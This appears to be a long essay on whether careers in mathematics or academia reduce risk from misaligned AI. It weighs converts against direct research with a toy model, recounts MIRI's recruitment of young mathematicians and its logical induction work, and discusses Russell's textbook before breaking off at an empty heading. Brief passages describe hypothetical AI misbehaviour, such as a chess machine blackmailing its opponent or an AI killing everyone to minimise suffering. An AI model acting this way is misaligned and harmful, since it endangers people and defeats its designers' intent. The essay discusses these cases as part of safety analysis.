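# Whether a career in mathematics or academia can reduce the risk from unfriendly AI

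## The question and how two careers can be compared

"Unfriendly AI" is a phrase from the 2000s and early 2010s for a very capable AI system whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare. Most writers now use "misaligned AI" to mean much the same thing. People who used the older phrase were worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI and also covers testing and security. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. Much of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

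For a mathematician or computer scientist who wants to reduce the risk from unfriendly AI, the obvious course is direct work, meaning AI safety research or policy. The alternative is to hold a university post and try to change what future AI researchers know, care about and do with their careers. This is a form of field-building, which is work meant to increase the number, skill or quality of people in a field. An early guide, *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, makes a similar distinction between direct work on the problem and "meta-work", which gathers money, skills and allies. Its warning, based on experience, is that people who do only meta-work for a while have a good chance of never doing anything else.

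### Why a teacher might do more than a researcher

Most people who build advanced AI first spend several years in a university, many of them in a mathematics or computer science department. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) examines how many such people American education could train, including engineers and research scientists at companies like OpenAI and the skilled workers who make the hardware. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 62.75% of those who finished an AI doctorate in the United States or Canada in 2024 went into industry and 31.59% into academia. So some of a professor's former students end up working at the companies, while others teach the next set of students.

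Sánchez Baquedano (2025) reported in *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* that most of OpenAI's recruits come from Stanford and the University of California, and that the ten universities that supply the most are all American. The article is very short and rests on a single dataset, so it deserves only a little weight. If it is roughly right, a professor at Stanford teaches a fair number of the people who will shape AI, while an equally good professor at most other universities teaches very few.

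The other half of the argument concerns what the same person would achieve as a researcher. One more researcher adds only one person's work, and at a popular employer somebody else would probably have taken the job. Worse, the work may speed up the development of the AI it is supposed to make safe. The post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* says bluntly that the answer to whether to join a frontier lab "is always 'No'", because the labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines and none is on track to keep them compatible with human life. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, takes a milder view. It says that most jobs at these companies hasten powerful AI, and that even alignment research can do so. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's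 judgements of its answers. It made models easier to control but arguably also sped up the whole field.

The claim is that a professor can increase the amount of work other people do on the problem, while a researcher contributes only their own. David Krueger, now a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, wrote in *AI x-risk reduction* that for most people, influence on others could easily be the bigger source of impact.

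Replaceability is the weakest part of this argument. 80,000 Hours rejects it as an excuse for taking a harmful job ("someone else would do it anyway"). An employer who offers someone a job usually thinks they are better than the next applicant, and high salaries and quick hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. For the same reasons, a good safety researcher is hard to replace. People can also do direct work outside frontier labs, in government institutes, non-profits and academic groups, and the objection about speeding up AI applies much less to them.

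The comparison rests on counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens when someone takes an action and what would have happened otherwise. People tend to apply this idea to researchers but not to professors. If one candidate turns down a post in algebra, the department hires another, and the students still learn algebra. A professor who believes unfriendly AI is a danger but teaches only the usual course therefore has almost no effect on the risk. The professor's counterfactual effect comes only from doing what the runner-up would not have done, such as giving a lecture on AI risk, suggesting an unusual thesis topic or talking with students about where to work.

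### How a university post reaches people

Lectures reach the most people, with the least contact per person. A lecturer with a hundred new students a year teaches two thousand in twenty years, but each student attends for only a few dozen hours, and most will never build an AI system.

Supervision, by contrast, reaches few people but involves long contact with each. A doctorate usually takes four to six years, during which the supervisor helps choose the problem, criticises the work, writes references and introduces the student to employers. A professor will supervise perhaps a couple of dozen students in a career. Supervision seems the part of university work most likely to change someone's career, though a student who picks a supervisor known for AI safety was probably already leaning towards the field.

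A professor can support a student group with very little effort, by finding a room, giving a talk or signing a form. Students do most of the work, so it is also hard to say how much of the result to credit to the professor.

Influence on colleagues works through hiring committees, curricula and a department's sense of which topics are respectable. That sense was long an obstacle. Until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe", Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how safety research came to be done mostly outside universities. A colleague whose reputation rests on other work is well placed to change that view. Unlike students, colleagues are also already trained, which matters a good deal in the arithmetic below.

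Public authority comes from the institution as much as from the person. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, and argues that safety researchers gave up this inherited trust by building their own institutions. A professor can also speak freely. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's research papers for anything unflattering.

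Finally, professors do their own research, so the choice is never quite between influence and research. They are limited by money and access. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, and the companies keep their best models closed. This hurts experimentalists far more than people who prove theorems. Research can also persuade. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a post from the early online debate about unfriendly AI, proposed winning over AI researchers with a hundred good safety papers in the right journals. Critics replied that persuasion only delays the danger.

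### A simple model

The following calculation is an illustration. Nobody has measured its inputs, and the point of it is to show which of them matter.

Suppose a professor changes *m* careers a year, so that *m* people a year who would have done something else go into AI safety. Each convert needs *L* years of training before doing anything useful. The decisive period ends in *T* years, after which more human work no longer alters the outcome. Nobody converted in the professor's first year is useful until year *L*. From then on the number of working converts climbs steadily from zero to *m*(*T* − *L*) at the end. Plotted against time it makes a triangle, and the area of the triangle is the total work done:

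person-years from converts = *m*(*T* − *L*)² / 2

One direct researcher who starts today supplies *T* person-years. With one convert every two years (*m* = 0.5) and five years of training (*L* = 5), the two careers compare like this:

| Years until the decisive period ends (*T*) | Person-years from the professor's converts | Person-years from one direct researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 |
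| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 56 | 20 |
| 30 | 156 | 30 |

The professor's total is far below the researcher's over seven years, equal to it at just under twelve, and far above it over twenty. This is because the researcher's total grows in proportion to the time available, while the professor's grows with the square of the time left after training.

Changing *m* moves the break-even point less than one might guess. With one convert a year instead of one every two years, the professor breaks even after a little over nine years, and with one every four years, after about sixteen and a half. The training time matters at least as much. If converts need only one year of training, because they are already working mathematicians or computer scientists, the professor breaks even in under six years. Someone who expects powerful AI soon would therefore do better to persuade colleagues than first-year undergraduates.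 Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly argues that outreach to school and university students looks much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 than if that happens by 2035 or 2045.

A reasonable value for *T* depends on timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of ability. Experts disagree widely about them. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and he repeated that figure in an August interview with Robert Wiblin. That is twelve years from 2026, almost exactly the break-even point. But Ord insists that a single year is a poor summary of his view, since his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

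That uncertainty favours the professor, again because of the square. If horizons of seven and twenty years are equally likely, the researcher supplies 13.5 person-years on average and the professor's converts supply between 28 and 29, compared with only 18 at a fixed horizon of 13.5 years. Most of the converts' average comes from the twenty-year case. Ord reaches a similar view without the formula. He lists training students, founding research fields and finishing a PhD among the things that mostly do worse than quicker options over three years but can do much better over longer spans, and he suspects that people worried about AI underrate them.

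A person-year of safety research in 2045 may be worth less than one today, which is a problem for arguments that rely on the long scenarios. Few people do the work now, so each has more influence, and Forethought expects governments and other funders to have taken up much of the problem if AI arrives late. If the value of a person-year halves every ten years, the professor's lead over a twenty-year horizon shrinks from nearly 3:1 to a bit under 2:1.

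There is an argument for the opposite adjustment. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), pointed out that research done long before a threat arrives may aim at the wrong problem, and could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. But early movement-building might yield a hundred later hours for each hour spent. He recommended field-building for the next decade or so and technical work after that. That decade is over, so on his schedule the case for teaching instead of doing technical work was stronger in 2014 than it is today. The hundred-to-one figure was also a guess.

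### What the formula leaves out

Some converts will speed up AI. A student who learns that AI could be dangerous also learns that it could be enormously powerful, and one reader of *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* worried that AI researchers would believe in the power and dismiss the danger. Other converts will join a safety team and gradually lose the concern about risk that their supervisor instilled. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues and pay at a frontier lab can have this effect. If a quarter of the converts end up in capabilities research, and each of their years cancels a year of safety work, the professor's net contribution falls from 56 person-years to 28. At one half it is zero, and beyond that the professor has done net harm.

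Then there are the people who would have converted anyway. The model defines them away, but in real life nobody can see which they are. A student who asks to write a thesis on alignment may only have wanted a supervisor. If half the apparent converts are of this kind, the total halves again, and break-even moves out to about sixteen and a half years. (Fairness requires the same discount for the researcher. If the next applicant would have done half as much good in the job, the researcher's 20 person-years count as 10.)

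The formula also treats all researchers as equally able, though people differ a great deal in ability. A researcher three times as productive as the average convert supplies the equivalent of 60 ordinary person-years over twenty years, slightly more than the converts do. This is a problem for the original claim, because those best placed to win a chair at a leading university are often the ones whose own research would be worth most. Differences in ability can also favor teaching, as when a mediocre researcher teaches a brilliant one. More elaborate estimates try to correct for quality. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses models built for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and measures the benefit of student groups, courses and stipends in "quality-adjusted research years". The professor's own papers should also be counted. A professor who spends half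 the working week on safety research breaks even with a full-time researcher after a little more than nine years instead of twelve.

Finally, the model leaves out the time and competition involved in getting a professorship. It counts from the day a professor begins to teach, but someone finishing a first degree must complete a doctorate, often take a temporary research job, and then compete for a tenure-track post, which leads to a permanent professorship after a review some years later. If all this takes only six years, the converts' total over twenty years drops from 56 person-years to 20, no more than the direct researcher's if the student could have started research at once. With a one-in-three chance of getting the post, the expected total drops to about 7, plus whatever the student contributes after missing out. Someone who is already a professor can use the full 56 when comparing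 the two careers.

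## The Singularity Institute's search for young mathematicians

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small California non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, helped found in 2000. It worked on the risk from unfriendly AI when hardly any university department took the subject seriously. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about how to reason well, and a fair number of its readers came to share the institute's worry. Many were students or young scientists who had not yet settled on a career.

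### What the forum argued about

In *Best career models for doing research?* (December 2010), a reader in Finland asked whether people who want to save the world through research should seek a university post. The reader estimated that a freelance journalist could live on one week's work a month and do research for the other three, while a professor loses time to grants, administration and teaching. One person replied that heavy administrative work usually begins only ten to fifteen years after starting graduate school, and that independent researchers underestimate the value of very able colleagues. A postdoctoral researcher recommended a doctorate because it can provide four years of funding with little supervision. The participants discussed universities as places to do research, and mentioned teaching mainly as a demand on researchers' time.

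Another reader was already writing a doctoral thesis in pure mathematics, on constructing a p-adic L-function, an object from number theory, for a certain family of symmetries. The student had decided that this was "not the way to go" for anyone hoping to do something for humanity. The student could live on $15,000 to $20,000 a year, but finding a job was harder. A doctorate in pure mathematics seemed to qualify its holder only for academia, where competing for temporary posts would leave no time to work on existential risk. The student had written to the institute about its visiting fellowships and received no reply, which someone attributed to the spam filter.

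Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, raised a more general worry with a graduate student in machine vision who wanted to teach mathematics at a research university. Dai was unsure whether scientific progress was good at the time. Most advances, Dai argued, increase demand for computing hardware and make the economy grow, which pays for faster computers and so brings dangerous AI closer. They do much less to help with the philosophical problems that people must solve to make AI safe. Another participant thought the great majority of science was neutral but named mathematics among a few exceptions, because a fast general method for solving logical puzzles could make an AI suddenly much more powerful. A proof that no such method exists, however, would be reassuring. The student thought the trouble with friendly AI was that it was "such a cloistered and closed-off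 field", with almost no money for newcomers.

The institute's reputation was a further obstacle. A graduate student in pure mathematics complained in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that most of the clever people the student knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe him. They had read remarks in which he seemed to claim that almost nobody else could bring the world to safety. Because such claims may put people off the whole subject, the student concluded that donations to the institute did net harm, and urged donors to hold back until its staff took more care. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, answered (as the student understood it) that anyone so easily put off was too irrational to be of much use. Carl Shulman, a researcher there, thought the institute's net influence was still positive. Both sides relied on personal impressions, and in 2014 the student added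 a note conceding that the original picture had been somewhat unrepresentative and that the criticisms no longer applied.

### The price of a safety culture

The call for a "safety culture" among AI researchers came out of an evening's brainstorming at a training camp in 2011. The hundred good papers that *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* proposed were meant to change the habits of a whole profession, and the proposal came with a price. Suppose that one researcher, drawn at random from the field, has the insight that leads to advanced AI, and that humanity survives only if this researcher takes safety seriously. Let *A* be the risk from AI (10%), *R* the share of researchers whom a hundred good papers would win over (30%), and *C* the cost of a paper ($100,000, roughly a graduate student's year). Each dollar then reduces the risk by

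*A* × *R* / (100 × *C*) = 0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

Multiplied by seven billion people, that is 21 lives per dollar. (The post gives "a little over two", which looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

Yudkowsky's main objection was that becoming worried about safety does not teach a researcher how to build a safe AI, which may need a completely different design. Another commenter made a rough estimate that divided the benefit by ten, because a competitor may finish before the careful researcher, and again by thirty, because most researchers who are persuaded would not know how to be careful. The estimate still came to only about fourteen dollars per life saved, mostly because it started from a figure of 10%. One sceptic proposed 0.000001% instead, which would make digging wells in Africa far more cost-effective.

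One participant gave Yudkowsky a good reply, though, which is close to the claim about professors. They wrote that the point of persuading academics is more to get some of them working on safety than to make them hesitate before building something dangerous. Universities have far more clever people than the institute would ever employ, and they already have a system for paying them to think about what interests them. Someone else added the familiar proviso that a message to graduate students is useful mainly if advanced AI is a long way off.

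Nobody in the discussion could cite an encouraging precedent. When one reader asked whether anyone had ever changed an academic discipline by paying for papers, the example offered was the tobacco industry. The institute had raised money for a list of academic papers in 2010, but Shulman reported that the staff had badly underestimated how hard it was to get skilled people to write them. Several appeared after long delays.

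### Does friendly AI need more mathematics?

The institute's interest in mathematicians depended on an argument that people on LessWrong made in several forms. Engineers can build a powerful AI by trial and error. They can't use that method to show that an AI much cleverer than its makers will keep the goals they gave it, because the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. Showing this takes some kind of proof, or at least a theory good enough to predict the behaviour of systems nobody has yet built. So friendly AI needs deeper mathematics than unfriendly AI, and whatever makes mathematicians more productive should favour friendly AI.

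The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, as an invented example shows. Suppose unfriendly AI requires 10 years of mathematics and 20 of engineering, and friendly AI requires 40 years of mathematics and the same 20 of engineering. Unfriendly AI then arrives after 30 years and friendly AI after 60. If all mathematicians become twice as fast, unfriendly AI arrives after 25 years and friendly AI after 40. The gap halves to 15 years, but unfriendly AI still comes first, and five years sooner than before. If instead extra mathematicians work only on friendly AI and halve the time its mathematics takes, unfriendly AI arrives after 30 years and friendly AI after 40, a gap of 10 years. Directing a few good people to the right problem does more than making all mathematicians faster, and a mathematics lecturer who wants to reduce the risk should probably take this into account.

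One commenter pointed out that trial and error also needs some mathematics, and imagined a planet where it suddenly became easy to learn enough to play with neural networks, which would raise the risk there. This is roughly what happened on Earth over the next decade. The systems that now worry people came from enormous amounts of computing and experiment, and from mathematics that a good undergraduate can follow, which supports the half of the argument that concerns unfriendly AI. Whether friendly AI needs deep new mathematics is still an open question.

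### The plan of June 2012

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, wrote in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012) that friendly AI required people to invent new mathematics, so the institute was looking for young mathematicians and computer scientists. The post, one of a series on how money could reduce the risk from AI, argued that young people were more open to radical ideas, had less invested in a career, and were better at new mathematics.

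The institute's most successful recruiting tool so far was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long piece of fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry. It had surprisingly many readers in mathematics departments, and Muehlhauser wanted to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out at the leading departments. Promising students would also receive *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays from Oxford University Press. A summer programme called SPARC would teach rationality to school pupils with exceptional mathematical ability, at a cost of about $30,000. It would have no classes on existential risk, but the hope was that it would draw talented people towards doing good effectively. With more money, the institute would sponsor events such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and arrange for mathematicians who cared about the risk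 to talk to promising students individually.

The last item on the list was a document called *Open Problems in Friendly AI*. Muehlhauser hoped that even readers who thought AI risk was nonsense would see "sexy, interesting problems" in it and want to solve them.

The comments were friendly but mostly critical. On age, one reader asked whether the institute would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, then 60, if he offered to help. Muehlhauser said it would not. Another looked up a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, in which mathematicians' output peaks in the late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of the maximum, though the average quality of each contribution hardly changes with age. The same reader then remembered once citing studies in which the middle-aged did best, and decided to reread them. This is weak support for recruiting teenagers.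 The better reason to prefer the young is that they have not yet chosen a career.

Some readers feared that unsolicited books would make the institute look like a sect. Defenders replied that the book came from a respectable publisher, Oxford University Press, and that, unlike scripture, it collected essays by people who disagreed with one another.

The summer programme, SPARC, competed with existing mathematics camps such as Ross and PROMYS, which had experienced teachers and more money and drew on the same small pool of pupils. SPARC was to run from 6 to 13 August 2012, and a reader who checked the calendars of seven established camps found that three would still be in session. Another reader suggested letting those camps do the teaching and approaching their graduates a few years later. Muehlhauser answered that the other camps did not teach the same material or put pupils in touch with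 the institute.

The institute was better at finding mathematicians than at telling them what to work on. One reader found its recommended reading less intimidating than expected, and asked which problems were unusually hard and why the project needed elite mathematicians rather than ordinary graduate students. Muehlhauser admitted that he should have been able to hand over *Open Problems in Friendly AI* at that point, but nobody had written it yet. A second-year undergraduate who already believed in the cause asked how to find out whether he or she could be a researcher, and received an email address and a few reading suggestions.

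### SPARC and the workshops

According to Andrew Critch's *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, two former Olympiad contestants, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, organised SPARC's second summer with the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford. The instructors included Critch, a mathematician, and Nisan Stiennon, who was doing a doctorate in mathematics at Stanford.

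These four all went on to work on AI safety. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and led alignment research at OpenAI, where Stiennon also worked on RLHF. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. A very high proportion of the camp's staff became alignment researchers, but they were the ones already interested, so little of the credit belongs to the camp.

The evidence about the pupils is weaker. In a later appeal for money, *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, Critch wrote that the programme was "actually working" because former pupils had started or joined groups at Harvard and MIT concerned with effective altruism and the future of humanity, but he gave no numbers. Evan Chen, who attended the free summer camp in 2013 and 2014 and is now well known as an Olympiad coach, estimated in *Things SPARC* that about a quarter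 of the life skills he regularly used came from it. His estimate doesn't show whether the camp led pupils to work on AI risk.

School pupils also take longer to become researchers. A first degree takes four years and a doctorate five, so the training time in the formula from the previous section rises from five years to nine. A programme that converts one person every two years would then need a little over seventeen years to match a single full-time researcher, which SPARC would do in 2029. However, SPARC cost much less than a researcher. If $30,000 buys about a third of a graduate student's year, it would break even after about thirteen years, in 2025. Both estimates assume one real convert every two years, which nobody has shown.

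In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, shifted its effort from public outreach to the mathematics of friendly AI. It did this mainly through research workshops, where small groups of mathematicians and computer scientists worked together on its problems for several days. From 2014 it also paid the expenses of MIRIx groups, which volunteers organised in their own cities.

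That October the staff defended this strategy to Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who would later run Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), has Yudkowsky rejecting the idea that MIRI was trying to influence anyone. The community it was gathering was "more like a community of people who do research work." Yudkowsky had little hope of approaching some AI project thirty years later with a bundle of useful results, since safety had to be part of the design from the start. Muehlhauser had more worldly reasons for the emphasis on mathematics. Technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategic questions did, they got a better hearing from academics, and once the clever people had arrived they could think about strategy too. (Some workshop participants were already reading a draft of Nick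 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with Muehlhauser.)

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also saw a trade-off between technical research and outreach, which bears directly on a university career. The more technical safety research people do, the later in an AI's development they can add the results. If builders must instead design for safety from the start, less research is necessary, but persuading the builders takes much more outreach. Influence over future AI researchers should therefore have mattered more on MIRI's view of the problem than on Steinhardt's.

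Some people moved from the workshops into research. Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google, attended one in December 2013, joined the staff the next year and became executive director in 2015. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski worked together in the MIRIx group in Los Angeles as doctoral students and later became MIRI researchers. There seems to be no public count of participants or of how many returned to their old subjects, so the share who moved into this research can't be calculated. Hiring was slow in any case. MIRI's fundraiser in the autumn of 2016 raised $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of its target, and *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* (2016) warned that money was still limiting MIRI's hiring plans.

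### Logical induction

The best-known mathematics to come out of this effort is *Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant published in September 2016 with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor. It addresses a gap in probability theory. The usual rules require a perfectly consistent reasoner to give probability 1 to every provable statement. But someone who has not yet computed the trillionth digit of π would sensibly say there is a one in ten chance that it is a 7. The usual rules don't allow that answer, because the digit is a fixed fact. An AI that reasons about its own program, or about what a successor will do, constantly faces such questions, whose answers follow from what it knows but take too long to work out.

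The solution is an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, a slow, reliable process adds newly proved theorems to a public list, and the market sets a price for each share. The price is the reasoner's current probability that the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means 10%.

The traders are computer programs that look at the prices each day and decide what to buy and sell. A trader may use any strategy it can compute in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

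It is not obvious that such a market can exist, and constructing one takes most of the ingenuity. We list all the possible traders, give each a limited budget, and combine them into a single firm, with smaller and smaller weights for traders further down the list. If the firm cannot make unlimited profits, neither can any of its members. We then choose the day's prices so that the firm cannot gain. This is easy with a single statement. Let *f*(*p*) be the number of shares the firm wants at price *p*, and suppose that *f* changes continuously.

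- If *f*(*p*) = 0 for some price between 0 and 1, set that price. The firm does nothing.
- If the firm wants to buy at every price, set the price at 1. It pays a dollar for shares that can never be worth more than a dollar.
- If it wants to sell at every price, set the price at 0. It gives its shares away.

Either way, the firm makes no profit that day. Even when there are many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that suitable prices exist. The paper's algorithm searches for close approximations to these prices.

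This condition has several consequences. Suppose a fast program prints an endless series of true statements that take longer and longer to prove. If the market kept pricing them at 90 cents, a trader could buy every one and make ten cents on each. The condition rules this out, so the prices must approach $1, and they do so long before anybody proves the statements. By the same reasoning, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches ten cents for digits of π that no fast program can predict. The market's prices for statements about its own prices also become accurate.

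This is an elegant mathematical result from the kind of people the institute had set out to find, but its contribution to safety is modest. The algorithm is hopelessly slow, its guarantees apply in the long run with no useful deadline, and nothing in it gives an AI the right goals. Demski continued to build on it, and in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) he described his own essay on the subject as pointing to "an important shift in perspective".

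### Why MIRI changed course

By then MIRI had put much of its effort elsewhere. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced new lines of research alongside the older mathematical work, called agent foundations. The new work involved much more engineering and aimed to find a basis for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of adjusting a neural network in many small steps that nearly all modern AI uses. MIRI kept most of the new work secret by default, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to attract mathematicians by publishing interesting problems.

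In December 2020 Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He could not tell whether the staff had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. But he was clear that alignment had to be ready before advanced AI, so research that moved too slowly was worth giving up even if it might have succeeded eventually. MIRI spent over $7.4 million that year, part of it on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Its leaders were no more hopeful about most of the alignment proposals other groups were pursuing.

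Only the newer, secret programme failed in 2020, and MIRI continued some work on agent foundations. The larger change came a few years later. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction. But since the release of ChatGPT, policymakers had become willing to discuss the danger, and an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI had begun to seem possible. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) made public communication and policy the new top priority. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to shut down frontier AI development.

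The mathematicians suffered from the change. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reported that MIRI had eliminated the agent foundations team and that he had been out of work for over a month. A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) in a personal capacity, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. Some outsiders also criticised the new course. One reader of Bourgon's update predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would succeed mainly in putting people off technical research. Another asked why an organisation that wanted to convince governments published on forums instead of in peer-reviewed journals, much as the doubters had asked in 2010. One commenter answered that journals were ten to a hundred times slower, to which someone replied that MIRI had had time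 to publish in them because it had held these views for decades.

### Did the neat problems win anyone over?

The question came up again in 2026, after AI systems had begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had hoped to prove themselves. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a LessWrong post by a working mathematician, reports that eminent colleagues were leaving for OpenAI without having thought about existential risk for five minutes, and asks for help in reaching them. Its examples of outstanding mathematical ability are Critch, Christiano and Steinhardt, all of whom were on the staff of SPARC in 2013. One participant in the discussion recalled that from about 2012 to 2014 MIRI had described alignment as more a mathematical problem than a programming one, and had tried to divide it into attractive pieces. The participant asked whether this had ever won over anyone who would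 otherwise have dismissed the general argument, and whether it had produced any obviously useful work.

Nobody in the thread named such a person. The recruits whose histories are best known, including Soares and Garrabrant, do not settle the matter, because they came through LessWrong and knew the general argument before they saw the problems. The mathematics gave them a way to act on a worry they already had. That is worth something, but it is less than Muehlhauser hoped for, which was to attract people who thought the worry was silly.

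Benson-Tilsen, one of the five who wrote *Logical Induction*, was gloomier. He wrote in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that alignment is more of a philosophical problem than a mathematical one, and he did not believe that anyone could usefully point newcomers to the parts that matter. Even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades, he thought, would not come close to a solution. Another participant thought the trouble lay in the problems themselves. Many require proofs about arbitrary computer programs, which vary so much that hardly anything general can be proved about them. Others concern things that nobody has managed to define, such as what *would* follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Somebody must do philosophy before there is a theorem to prove, and the resulting theorem may no longer have much to do with AI. A second mathematician who had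 tried some of the problems agreed.

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, answered the question by making another attempt to recruit mathematicians. His survey for them had grown into a public collection of more than a hundred pages of open problems in eight research agendas, and he opened it to collaborators the same day. Claude and GPT had generated the problems. Muehlhauser had no such document to hand over in 2012. It is too early to say whether the collection will bring anybody into the field.

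The mathematician who started the thread had meanwhile been using the simpler method of talking to people. After these conversations, about twenty friends, colleagues and students had come to think the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 5%. Trying this with acquaintances looked riskier and less likely to work, because it seemed to depend on people already trusting the person who raised the subject.

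## Stuart Russell: a textbook, a research centre and its graduates

Unlike MIRI's recruits, who were mostly young and not yet established, Stuart Russell was a senior professor when he took up the same concern. He joined the computer science faculty at the University of California, Berkeley, after finishing a doctorate at Stanford in 1986, and later chaired the department. With Peter Norvig, who went on to direct research at Google, he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which a large share of today's AI researchers first learned the subject. His career should therefore be a good test of whether a university career can do much about unfriendly AI.

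### Risk in the textbook

The textbook's first edition appeared in the mid-1990s. More than 600 universities in 60 countries adopted the second edition, according to a bookseller's description, InformIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2003). MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) gave a figure of 1,200 universities for the third edition, and in the autumn of 2026 NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* gave a figure of over 1,500 in 135 countries. These figures presumably come from Russell and Norvig's own list, which may include a university if just one of its courses uses the book.

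In the third edition, from 2009, Russell and Norvig gave a paragraph or two each to five social risks, such as unemployment and the loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race. A machine might misread the world, as when a missile defence system detects a nonexistent attack. Its designers might give it the wrong goal, such as minimising human suffering, which it could achieve by killing everyone. Or its learning might change it in ways nobody intended, which they considered the most serious danger. They described Yudkowsky's argument for designing friendliness in from the start, and added that a very powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. They had also mentioned Friendly AI much earlier in the book, as *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* pointed out.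 But the full discussion came in a late chapter on philosophy, and the rest of the book taught students to build machines that maximise whatever objective somebody supplies.

Russell and Norvig (2020) moved the problem of unfriendly AI to the front of *Artificial Intelligence* for the fourth edition. Their new definition of an AI system allows for a machine that is uncertain what the people it works for really want. In the opening chapter they use "standard model" to mean the old assumption that people will give the machine a complete and correct objective, and they judge it inadequate for the long run. The assumption suits chess, where the rules define winning, but not self-driving, because a car whose only goal was safety would never leave the garage. Even a chess machine might blackmail its opponent if it were clever enough and its only goal were to win. Researchers also can't rely on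 trial and error once a system is in use in the world.

The rest of the book changed less. Russell and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material still follows the standard model, because almost all research does. The global edition has 29 chapters and more than a thousand pages. About 26 of those pages are on the risks and benefits of AI, unknown preferences and ethics, and the ethics pages also cover topics such as privacy and fairness. A student can easily pass a course on search algorithms without reading those 26 pages.

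In *TI pioneer*, an interviewer for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR asked Russell whether he regretted not building safety into the book by 2010. "Or even 1994," he replied. He could not remember any computer science textbook of that time with a chapter on ethics, and none of the lecturers on his doctoral courses had mentioned the subject. He also admitted a technical oversight. The first edition's great achievement was to fit all existing AI research into one framework, the agent that maximises some measure of performance, but he had failed to notice that this framework rested on a doubtful assumption.

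Nobody seems to have studied whether the book's pages on risk ever changed what a reader did next. If 1,500 universities each teach forty students a year from the book, and one in ten thousand of those students turns towards AI safety because of it, that makes six people a year, twelve times the rate assumed for the professor in the simple model. The number of students and the share who change direction are both guesses. The same students also learn to build AI. Russell told ERR that the 2020 edition already contained the foundations of large language models, including how to build transformer networks and train them on huge amounts of text. Other textbooks would have taught those techniques anyway, but they would probably have left out the warning.

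### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

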